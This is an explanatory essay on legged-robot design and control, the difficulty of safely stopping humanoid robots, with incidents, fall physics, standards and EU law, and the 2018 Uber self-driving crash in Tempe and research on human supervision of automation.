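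A large disturbance, unlike a small one, may prevent the machine from completing its step. If the hip moves too slowly, it falls back before reaching the top of its arc. If it moves too fast, the free leg may not arrive in time to catch it. Many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the supporting leg's starting speed. In mid-stride, a typical machine survives a push up to about a quarter as hard as the one that would topple it standing still with its legs locked apart. Quick recovery from small errors does not guarantee resistance to large ones. McGeer found that a design with a slightly unstable gait could withstand a harder push than one with a more stable gait, so a designer might reasonably choose the less stable design and add a little active control.

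The gait also depends on precise construction. Moving the legs' centres of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changed how it felt to launch the machine. A little friction in the hip can make steady walking impossible, so McGeer used ball bearings there.

### Three powered walkers and Asimo

To make such machines walk on level ground, engineers have to replace the energy that the slope provided. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) presented three robots that walk this way, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT. When one foot of the Cornell robot lands, it triggers a spring that extends the other ankle and pushes the robot forward. A motor rewinds the spring between steps, and the hip swings freely. The Delft robot uses air-driven artificial muscles at the hip to swing the free leg forward. When the robot leans to one side, its tilted ankle joints steer it that way, as on a skateboard, which helps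 keep it upright. The MIT robot has motors only in its ankles and learns how to use them.

Collins and colleagues compared these robots with people and with Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, whose computer continuously controlled every joint angle. They measured the cost of transport, which is the energy a walker uses divided by its weight and by the distance it covers. The mechanical cost counts only the work that motors or muscles do on the joints, while the total cost includes all the energy the walker consumes.

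| Walker | Total cost | Mechanical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | At least 0.02 (estimate) |
| Asimo | 3.2 (estimate) | 1.6 (estimate) |

The Cornell robot weighed 12.7 kilograms and ran on 11 watts, including its electronics. Counting all the energy used, Asimo needed about 16 times as much for its weight to walk the same distance. Andy Ruina of Cornell told Scientific American that in other robots "the motors are fighting themselves", meaning that some brake while others push.

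The Cornell figures alone make the comparison with Asimo look more clear-cut than it is. In a draft of the paper, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), the team calculated Asimo's total energy use per unit of weight and distance from its battery capacity, weight and speed, and guessed the mechanical part by assuming that half the electrical energy reached the joints. Two of the three new robots also used more total energy than Asimo on this measure. In the supplement to the published paper, *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005), the team attributes this to the Delft robot's compressed-gas supply and to the MIT robot's powerful computer, which used a lot of energy for such a light, slow machine. These explanations are fair, since neither has much to do with the legs, but only the Cornell robot showed that a complete machine of this kind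 can walk as efficiently as a person.

### Central control and layered control

Asimo's design reflects the usual view of robot control, in which a central computer senses the surroundings, updates an internal model, plans an action and commands the motors to carry it out. On a rival view, behaviour arises from the body, the controller and the surroundings together, and no single part needs to contain a description of the whole. Tamara Lorenz, who studies how people and robots interact, defends this rival view. In *Computers as Brains* (2026), she traces the usual view to the idea that the brain is a computer and the body its peripheral equipment.

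In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks put the second view into practice by building controllers in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors fairly directly and has its own task, such as avoiding obstacles. The layers run in parallel, and some can suppress the output of others. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, quote his advice "to use the world as its own model".

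Brooks's team used this design for Herbert, a mobile robot that collected empty cans. When its laser scanner detected a can, one layer steered towards it while another used infrared sensors to avoid collisions. Once the gripper had closed, the robot used errors in the arm's joint angles to gauge the can's weight and how firmly to hold it. Herbert found its way back to the bin by retracing a path it had recorded on the way out. That record is at least a rudimentary model, although Lorenz says that Herbert worked without a plan or model of the world. Lorenz also says that the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which has a similar architecture, copes with millions of different homes.

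Lorenz accepts that central control works very well in factories, but she objects to using it for robots among people, where almost anything might matter and an engineer cannot list it all in advance. Engineers therefore restrict the robot to a few actions in one setting, and its model is of little use elsewhere. People and robots also adapt to each other, so a design that treats the person as one more object to recognise and predict leaves out how the person adapts to the robot. She recommends modelling the interaction itself, including the robot's shape and way of moving. One of her examples is Kismet, a robot head that drew back when people came too close.

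Lorenz's most direct evidence about physical cooperation is a study of handovers by Medina and colleagues (2016). They found that when people pass objects to each other, both partners continually adjust hand and arm to the share of the load they are carrying, and the giver's grip loosens as the receiver takes more of the weight. Medina and colleagues then wrote a robot controller based on this pattern. It treats the meeting point as an attractor towards which both partners' movements converge, and it transfers the load gradually. In a second experiment, people exchanged objects with a robot that used either this controller or a conventional threshold-based one. The new controller made the passing phase significantly shorter and reduced both the internal forces and the work that person and robot had to do. Lorenz does not give the size of these improvements.

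This is good evidence for modelling both partners together, but much weaker evidence against central control, because the successful controller is also a program with a model of two arms and a shared load. The experiment compared a better model of handovers with a cruder one, and an engineer who believes in central computers could adopt the better one and still believe in them. Lorenz notes that her sample was small because few robots of the kind she favours exist.

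### What a command cannot change

When a body does part of the work, its controller has less to do. The Cornell robot's program is 68 lines long and receives about 20 bits of sensor information per step, roughly as much as four letters of the alphabet. Most of that information is about the robot's own joints.

The drawback is that a person has little to command. According to Collins and colleagues, the Cornell robot has "only one capability, walking forward", and its mechanical design determines its speed and path. Once launched, it most often failed by walking into a wall or off the end of its table. Someone watching would have seen this coming and had time to act, but the robot had no input for turning, so the person could only catch it. The robot therefore failed the first of the five conditions of control.

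In McGeer's idealised walker, the time each step takes depends only on gravity, the size of the leg and how its mass is distributed. The machine goes faster by taking longer steps in the same time. If every part were twice as long, each step would take about 40 per cent longer. A user who wants quicker steps needs different legs, or a motor that moves the leg faster than it would naturally move.

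Designers can return some of this control to the user by making a property of the body adjustable. McGeer suggested shifting the legs' centres of mass during the walk to change the gait from one step to the next. The Delft robot's muscles stiffen as their air pressure rises, so its computer can change how springy the hip is. The MIT robot has two motors in each ankle, which let it start, stop and steer. Some ramp walkers, by contrast, balance only while moving and would fall if they stopped.

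Soft robot arms have the same problem in a more extreme form. A silicone arm might have three air chambers running along its length. Raising the pressure in one chamber stretches that side, and the arm bends away from it. The computer sets only three pressures, but the arm can bend at every point. Even a crude model with ten segments, each able to bend in two directions, uses 20 angles to describe the arm's shape.

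Such a model can pass the rank test for small movements if its ways of vibrating differ enough for the chambers to affect them separately. The arm could then pass through any nearby combination of angles and speeds, but it could not stay in most of them. Near its rest position, each set of three pressures has just one resting shape, so three numbers determine every shape the arm can hold in free air, while describing an arbitrary shape takes 20. With full-length chambers, the shapes it can hold are roughly arcs of a circle. If a technician needs an S-shape to reach around a pipe, no set of pressures will produce it, and the designer would have to divide the chambers into sections with separate air supplies.

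The arm's softness also produces useful behaviour without commands. When the arm closes on a cup, the cup determines how each segment bends. If the arm bumps into someone, it gives way even when the software has failed. A rigid arm needs sensors and a working program to do the same, so there are good reasons to build some behaviour into the body, where commands cannot change it.

### Narrow machines and trained ones

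Critics can fairly object that these machines do very little. Even at its best tuning, the Cornell robot walked successfully in only about 30 per cent of attempts, and it fell on uneven ground. Asimo, by contrast, could turn, step sideways, climb stairs and stand on one foot. Hoffmann and Pfeifer, who are sympathetic to the approach, concede that the body alone cannot solve most of the problems a robot faces. Robots that only react to their sensors cannot learn from experience or predict what will happen next.

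The usual reply is that a well-designed body makes the controller's task easier and need not replace it. The MIT robot supports this. Its makers first checked that it could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked. On level ground, its learning program then made small random changes to 35 parameters at every step and adjusted them to make the gait more stable. The robot typically learned to walk in ten minutes, or about 600 steps, without simulation, and it kept adapting as it crossed bricks, tiles and carpet. Earlier attempts to train two-legged robots had needed either movements programmed in advance or far more trials. Mechanical design can also reduce the number of motors a robot needs. Discover's *Introducing the Simplest Walking Robot* describes Mugatu, a robot without knees whose curved feet let it roll from side to side as it walks, so that one motor can do work that usually takes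 several. These examples are all about walking, however, and do not show that shaping the body helps much with tasks such as sorting laundry.

By 2025 and 2026, engineers were commonly training humanoid robots to walk in simulation, where training can run for far longer than a physical robot would last. A controller trained this way fits each view only partly. It runs on a central computer, but it can turn sensor readings into motor commands without an explicit plan, and what it learns depends on the body it was trained with. Because one body can learn many movements, engineers also have less reason to build a separate machine for each.

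Lorenz doubts learned behaviour, arguing that it works only within the range of its training data. She values the embodied approach partly because it avoids opaque machine learning. Robots that copy an expert give her argument some support, at least where the demonstrations were too uniform, because their errors compound.

Training can put a robot's behaviour outside the user's control, much as springs and limb lengths do. If the designers trained a controller to walk at only one speed, the user cannot command another. But the designers can retrain the controller without building new legs, and on the MIT robot that kind of retraining took minutes.

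## Humanoid robots that cannot safely be switched off

In August 2026, a humanoid robot on a stand at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell over and thrashed its arms and legs while staff tried to hold it down. Cutting the power is the obvious response with most machines, but a standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Without power it falls, and it weighs several dozen kilograms.

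### What the videos show

A visitor filmed the Beijing robot rolling on the floor, and staff at the stand tried to calm it but could not, according to RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), citing the Chinese portal Cnwest. NDTV adds that the robot's remote-control connection had reportedly failed before it fell, and that several engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. Adnkronos also says the remote had stopped working, and mentions a second robot at the conference that ran too fast, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier.

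The video shows the robot thrashing and people holding it down, but it cannot show whether a radio link failed. The social-media post that NDTV reproduces says only that the remote "reportedly died". None of the three outlets names or quotes the robot's maker. A lost link would explain why the staff could not command the robot, but not why its limbs kept moving.

The second well-known incident, in which nobody was hurt, took place on 7 September in Shaoxing, in eastern China. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the operator started the robot's programme, and a few seconds later the robot moved towards him and kicked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another kick, picked up the remote and walked away, and the robot finished with something like a martial-arts bow. Khaama Press reports that the dodged kick came before the one that hit the remote.

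Reports disagree about the cause. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. The Russian state outlet does not name the developers, and Khaama Press writes that they have not announced any cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the other reports do not confirm this. The robot's bow suggests that it may have been performing a fixed martial-arts routine while the engineer stood in the way, but this is also a guess. Whatever the cause, the operator was without his remote control for a few seconds.

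Makers have said little about similar incidents. In June 2026, a robot performing martial-arts movements kicked a boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database, there were no clear barriers, the robot was probably a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the exact cause is unknown. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the mistake was to let children stand within reach of its legs. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, and the company did not answer questions from the Global Times (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026).

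After a customer pushed a robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, the robot approached the customer and made kicking movements until staff intervened. According to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could have caused the movements. People share clips of such incidents because they are startling, so the clips don't show how often humanoids fail.

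### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a stop under power and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a stop under power and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0, which cuts power immediately, usually works well for a factory arm bolted to the floor, because brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off. A standing humanoid without such brakes goes limp and collapses. Brakes would help if it were standing still with its weight over its feet, but if they locked its joints in mid-stride, it would topple.

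Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a case study from a company that sells motor controllers, says that Safe Torque Off, the usual way of performing an electronic category 0 stop, "doesn't work on two legs". A category 2 stop would let the robot stand still and keep balancing. But the software would still control the motors, so this stop is of little use if the software has gone wrong.

Cutting the power is much safer when the robot cannot fall. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a Unitree H1 that lashed out while hanging from a frame during a test in a Chinese factory. The engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. The Beijing robot could not fall either once it was on its back. A category 0 stop would then have been about as safe as it ever is for a humanoid, but the staff apparently had no quick way to trigger one. A humanoid carries its own battery, so staff cannot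 unplug it, and a button on its body is hard to reach while its limbs are flailing.

### How fast a humanoid falls

The simplest model of a falling humanoid is an inverted pendulum, with all the mass at a height h on a weightless leg that pivots at the ankle. If the centre of mass is a horizontal distance x in front of the ankle, gravity accelerates it further forward. For small leans,

x'' = (g/h) x

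If the robot starts at rest with a lean of x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀ cosh(pt), with p = √(g/h)

Here p is the unstable pole from the stick-balancing calculation, again about 3.1 per second for a centre of mass 1 metre up. A lean of 5 centimetres grows to 30 centimetres after about 0.8 seconds, when cosh(pt) reaches 6.

Well before then, the robot's ankles can no longer stop the fall. The capture point is where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest upright above it. Engineers calculate it as x + v/p, where v is the forward speed of the centre of mass. In this model the capture point is at x₀e^(pt), so it moves away faster than the robot leans.

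| Time since the power cut | Lean | Capture point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.35 s | 8 cm | 15 cm |
| 0.5 s | 12 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.7 s | 23 cm | 45 cm |
| 0.8 s | 30 cm | 60 cm |

Suppose the toes reach 15 centimetres in front of the ankle. If power returned within 0.35 seconds, the robot could recover by pressing down with its toes. After that it would have to take a step, and the longer the delay, the longer the step. If power never returned, the mass would hit the ground after about 1.3 seconds at 4.4 metres per second, the same speed as if it had been dropped from 1 metre. The model ignores that a real robot's mass is spread out, which slows the toppling, and that its knees buckle.

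A person expecting a signal, with a thumb on the button, takes about a quarter of a second to press it. The disengaged drivers in the study that NHTSA cites took 0.7 seconds to respond to a warning, and by then this robot would need to take a 45-centimetre step to recover its balance. A person is therefore too slow to catch a falling humanoid by remote control, as the delay limit for balancing sticks also suggests. If the button triggers a category 0 stop, pressing it starts the fall, and anyone beside the robot has little more than a second to get out of the way.

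### Lowering the robot before cutting the power

The most direct solution is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches, kneels or sits down before its motors lose power. Lowering its centre of mass from 1 metre to 40 centimetres cuts the energy of a possible fall by 60 per cent, and if the robot ends up resting on a wide enough base, it does not fall. But crouching takes time and depends on the legs, sensors and balance software whose failure may be the reason for the stop.

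Designers can reduce this dependence with a stop circuit that does not run through the main computer. This circuit is too simple to balance a robot, but it can run a timer. When someone presses the button, the main computer gets, say, two seconds to make the robot crouch, and then the circuit cuts the power even if the robot has not crouched. The length of the delay is a compromise, because a faulty robot could kick someone before the power is cut. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, a vendor's proposal, similarly proposes keeping a predictable safety loop strictly separate from the robot's less predictable AI control.

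Some falls are unavoidable, for example after a motor breaks in mid-stride. If the other motors still work, the robot can bend its knees to reduce the height of the fall, turn away from a person, and land on padded parts of its body. It has about a second to do this, so the computer has to recognise the fall early. But if the computer reacts too readily, it will throw the robot to the ground after a stumble the robot could have recovered from.

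The POSITRON proposal also increases the distance the robot must keep from people, which it calculates as the sum of seven terms. The one new term is how far a falling robot can reach, which standards for factory arms leave out. The others include the person's approach, the robot's own movement before it stops, and errors in measuring their positions. For example, if a 1.7-metre robot falls like a plank, its fall zone extends about 1.7 metres. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes one second to detect her and stop, she covers another 1.6 metres. These two terms alone require 3.3 metres.

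Keeping people 3 metres away from a humanoid defeats much of its purpose. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes the roboticist Melonee Wise, who objects to robots that simply stop whenever a person comes too close, because a humanoid is useful for going out and touching things. A robot cannot help someone out of bed from that distance, so its makers have to make contact and falls less harmful.

Designers also have to decide what the robot does when it loses the signal from its remote control. The remote commonly sends a short signal several times a second, and if none arrives for, say, half a second, the robot starts a routine that needs no further commands. A robot on a level floor might stand still for a few seconds in case the signal returns and then sit down. On a staircase, it might do better to finish its step before stopping. The link also needs protection against intruders who could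 send their own commands.

Such a routine gives the robot a safe state to go to when the link fails. It would not have helped the engineer in Shaoxing if his remote kept transmitting after it left his hand. In that case, he would have needed a remote that also stops the robot when nobody is holding it.

### Controllers trained in simulation

All these routines depend on the software detecting the robot's state and having a suitable response. For many years engineers wrote walking software around a simplified model of the body, often the same inverted pendulum. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) quotes a researcher who says this model has "just gone by the wayside" since the arrival of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The pendulum still describes how a robot falls.

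The learned controller is usually a neural network, a large formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers. Its training typically goes as follows.

1. A simulator gives the network the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body, and a command such as a walking speed.
2. The network returns a target angle for each joint, perhaps 50 times per simulated second.
3. The simulator works out how the robot moves. A scoring rule awards points for following the command and deducts them for falls, jerky movements and wasted energy.
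4. After many attempts, the training program adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. Engineers vary the friction of the floor, the weight of the limbs and the delay in the sensors, and shove the robots at random, so that the network controlling them does not rely on one exact version of the world. The finished network still makes mistakes when it runs on a physical robot. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that with conventional motors the robot "just breaks" when this happens. He developed springier motors whose stiffness the computer can control, and they have become cheaper over the past decade.

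Designers often end a simulated attempt as soon as the robot's trunk touches the floor, since the rest would teach the network nothing about walking. The network may therefore never be trained on a robot lying on its back. If a physical robot ends up in that position, the network still sets a target angle for every joint, because it computes an output for any input, but nobody has chosen or checked those angles. Moving a leg usually changed the body's tilt in training but may barely change it on the floor, so the network may keep commanding large corrections that never work.

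This could produce the kind of thrashing seen in Beijing, though nobody has shown that it did, and the reports do not mention what kind of controller the robot had. Older software can fail in a similar way if it was written on the assumption that the feet are on the ground. An engineer can find that assumption by reading the hand-written rules, but not by reading the numbers in a neural network.

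Testing cannot cover every case either. Synapticon says a humanoid has 30 or more joints. With 30 joints, the angles and speeds make 60 numbers, and trying ten values of each would take 10⁶⁰ tests. Engineers therefore test a sample, which works well for situations like those in the sample. Someone standing next to the robot is in a worse position, because she cannot predict what the network will do next even if she can see the robot's limbs clearly. She then does not meet the second condition of control, that the person knows enough.

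Designers can include falls in the training and reward the robot for getting up again, so that falling is no longer an unfamiliar state. They can also add a simple rule outside the network. For example, if the body tilts by more than 60 degrees, the rule could disconnect the network and use the motors only as brakes, so that the limbs sink gently to the floor. Anyone can read and test such a rule, but it needs exceptions for robots that lie down on purpose or do side flips, and each exception adds another way for the rule to fail.

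### The draft ISO standard

No finished international safety standard yet covers machines that fall over when they lose power. The closest is ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines the robots it covers by their "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

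ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. In mid-2026, committee members were still reviewing the committee draft. A wider vote and a final text have to follow, and Franklin gives May 2028 as the target for publication. Employees of the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics help lead the American delegation. They know the machines well but also have a commercial interest in the result.

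The standard would not have applied to the incidents in Beijing or Xinjiang. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, as may be the case in many demonstrations. A second part, on installing robots in a particular workplace, is to follow separately.

China may go further. According to ITHome's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the country's industry ministry has invited comments on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including separate standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The proposed ethical design standard would require a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. These are proposals to write standards, and the requirements may change.

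### European rules on stopping and supervision

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. For a standing humanoid, this wording seems to favour a controlled crouch over an immediate power cut. The regulation also requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A control system whose behaviour evolves by itself must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

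The regulation has further rules for mobile machines that work without constant interaction with an operator, which appear to cover a humanoid walking around a warehouse by itself. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor information about what it is doing and warnings of danger. The supervisor may use this function to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but not to drive it in other ways. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. A robot that lost its link to the supervisor would therefore have to stop working, and its designer would have to ensure that it could stop without falling on someone.

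Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Whether a humanoid counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for and which product rules cover it.

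These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

Neither law explains how to stop a two-legged machine safely, since EU legislation usually leaves such details to technical standards. A product that follows a European standard officially listed for this purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026. Even if the international standard appears on schedule, it will come about 16 months after the Machinery Regulation starts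 to apply. Until then, each manufacturer must show through its own analysis and tests that its robot can stop without creating additional risks.

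## The Uber test car in Tempe: a person watching an automated driver

A car stays upright when it loses power, so it is much easier to stop safely than a standing humanoid. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44 (Streetsblog SF, 2019), could have stopped the car at any moment by pressing the brake, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

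The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's sensor records and video from a camera pointed at Vasquez.

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and its own driving software. On routes that Uber had mapped, the software did all the driving. Vasquez had supervisory control, which meant watching the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and taking over in an emergency. If she braked, steered or accelerated, the software would switch off at once.

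### The last six seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

| Time before impact | Speed | Software's classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, standing still |
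| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path; too late to steer around it; braking suppressed |
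| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after classifying the person consistently as a pedestrian for some time. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely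 encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added this delay because the software sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver with a sound when the delay began. If the danger was still there afterwards, the software braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

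Without the delay, by a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. It was about 22 metres from her when the delay began, and the braking force, building up at the permitted rate, would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its limit. After the crash Uber removed the delay, allowed the force to build up four times as fast, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. By the same calculation, these changes together would have brought the speed at impact below 40 km/h.

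The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left the Volvo system on.

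### Why people watch reliable machines badly

With both braking systems unavailable, avoiding the collision depended on Vasquez. Vasquez had about one second to notice Herzberg and start responding, whereas an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds, according to the NTSB.

While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her then. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. People therefore tend to miss more of a system's failures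 as it becomes more reliable.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on watching for rare events to find out why British radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people look at a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double step, which they had to report by pressing a key. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

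*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The claim is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his observers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. The half-hour limit also does not explain Vasquez's behaviour very well, because her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the drive, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

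Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, argued more broadly that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to the operator, including unexpected failures. The operator then has three difficulties.

1. Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After months of watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over when something is already wrong.
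2. Understanding a situation takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on much less.
3. Checking the computer may be impossible. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

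An alarm could monitor the system, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed. Requiring operators to write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The first difficulty hardly applies to Tempe, because Vasquez was an experienced driver who had completed at least three weeks of training, and braking for a pedestrian requires no rare skill. The third applies much better. The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg while the car drove on smoothly, so nothing in the car's motion suggested a problem. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

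### How long a takeover takes

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert because it was about to switch off, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. That is close to the average takeover time in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The paper defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

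The Uber car was about 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a bend and Herzberg was entering the next lane. At 19 metres per second (about 68 km/h), a car travels about 52 metres during an average takeover. With the braking that police tests showed to be possible in Tempe, it would need another 20 metres to stop. A driver who began an average takeover as the car left the bend would therefore have stopped 2 metres before the point of impact at 19 metres per second, but almost 3 metres past it at 20, the car's actual speed at the time.

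The circumstances of a takeover matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, with these average differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available rather than short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
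| A request to take over rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound rather than only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors or sit up properly, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. A quick takeover may involve a dangerous swerve.

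These averages are a poor guide to safety on the road. Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and most participants had more than one trial, which makes people faster. The averages also exclude drivers who did not react at all. Accidents depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

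### Monitoring, a second person and earlier warnings

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The European Union has required a distraction warning in every newly registered car since July 2026, though the requirement is not evidence that such warnings prevent crashes.

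If an alarm had sounded whenever Vasquez looked down for three seconds, her last look down would have set it off three seconds before the impact. With an average takeover time, she would have touched the controls with less than a third of a second left, much too late to stop. But she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes, and repeated alarms might have changed her behaviour well before Herzberg stepped into the road. Uber could have learned of this habit from video it already had, but its managers rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

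Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other monitored the software and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, partly so it could run more cars. The NTSB argues that the second person had also served as a backup observer and a reminder to the driver of her duties. Uber returned to two people after the crash.

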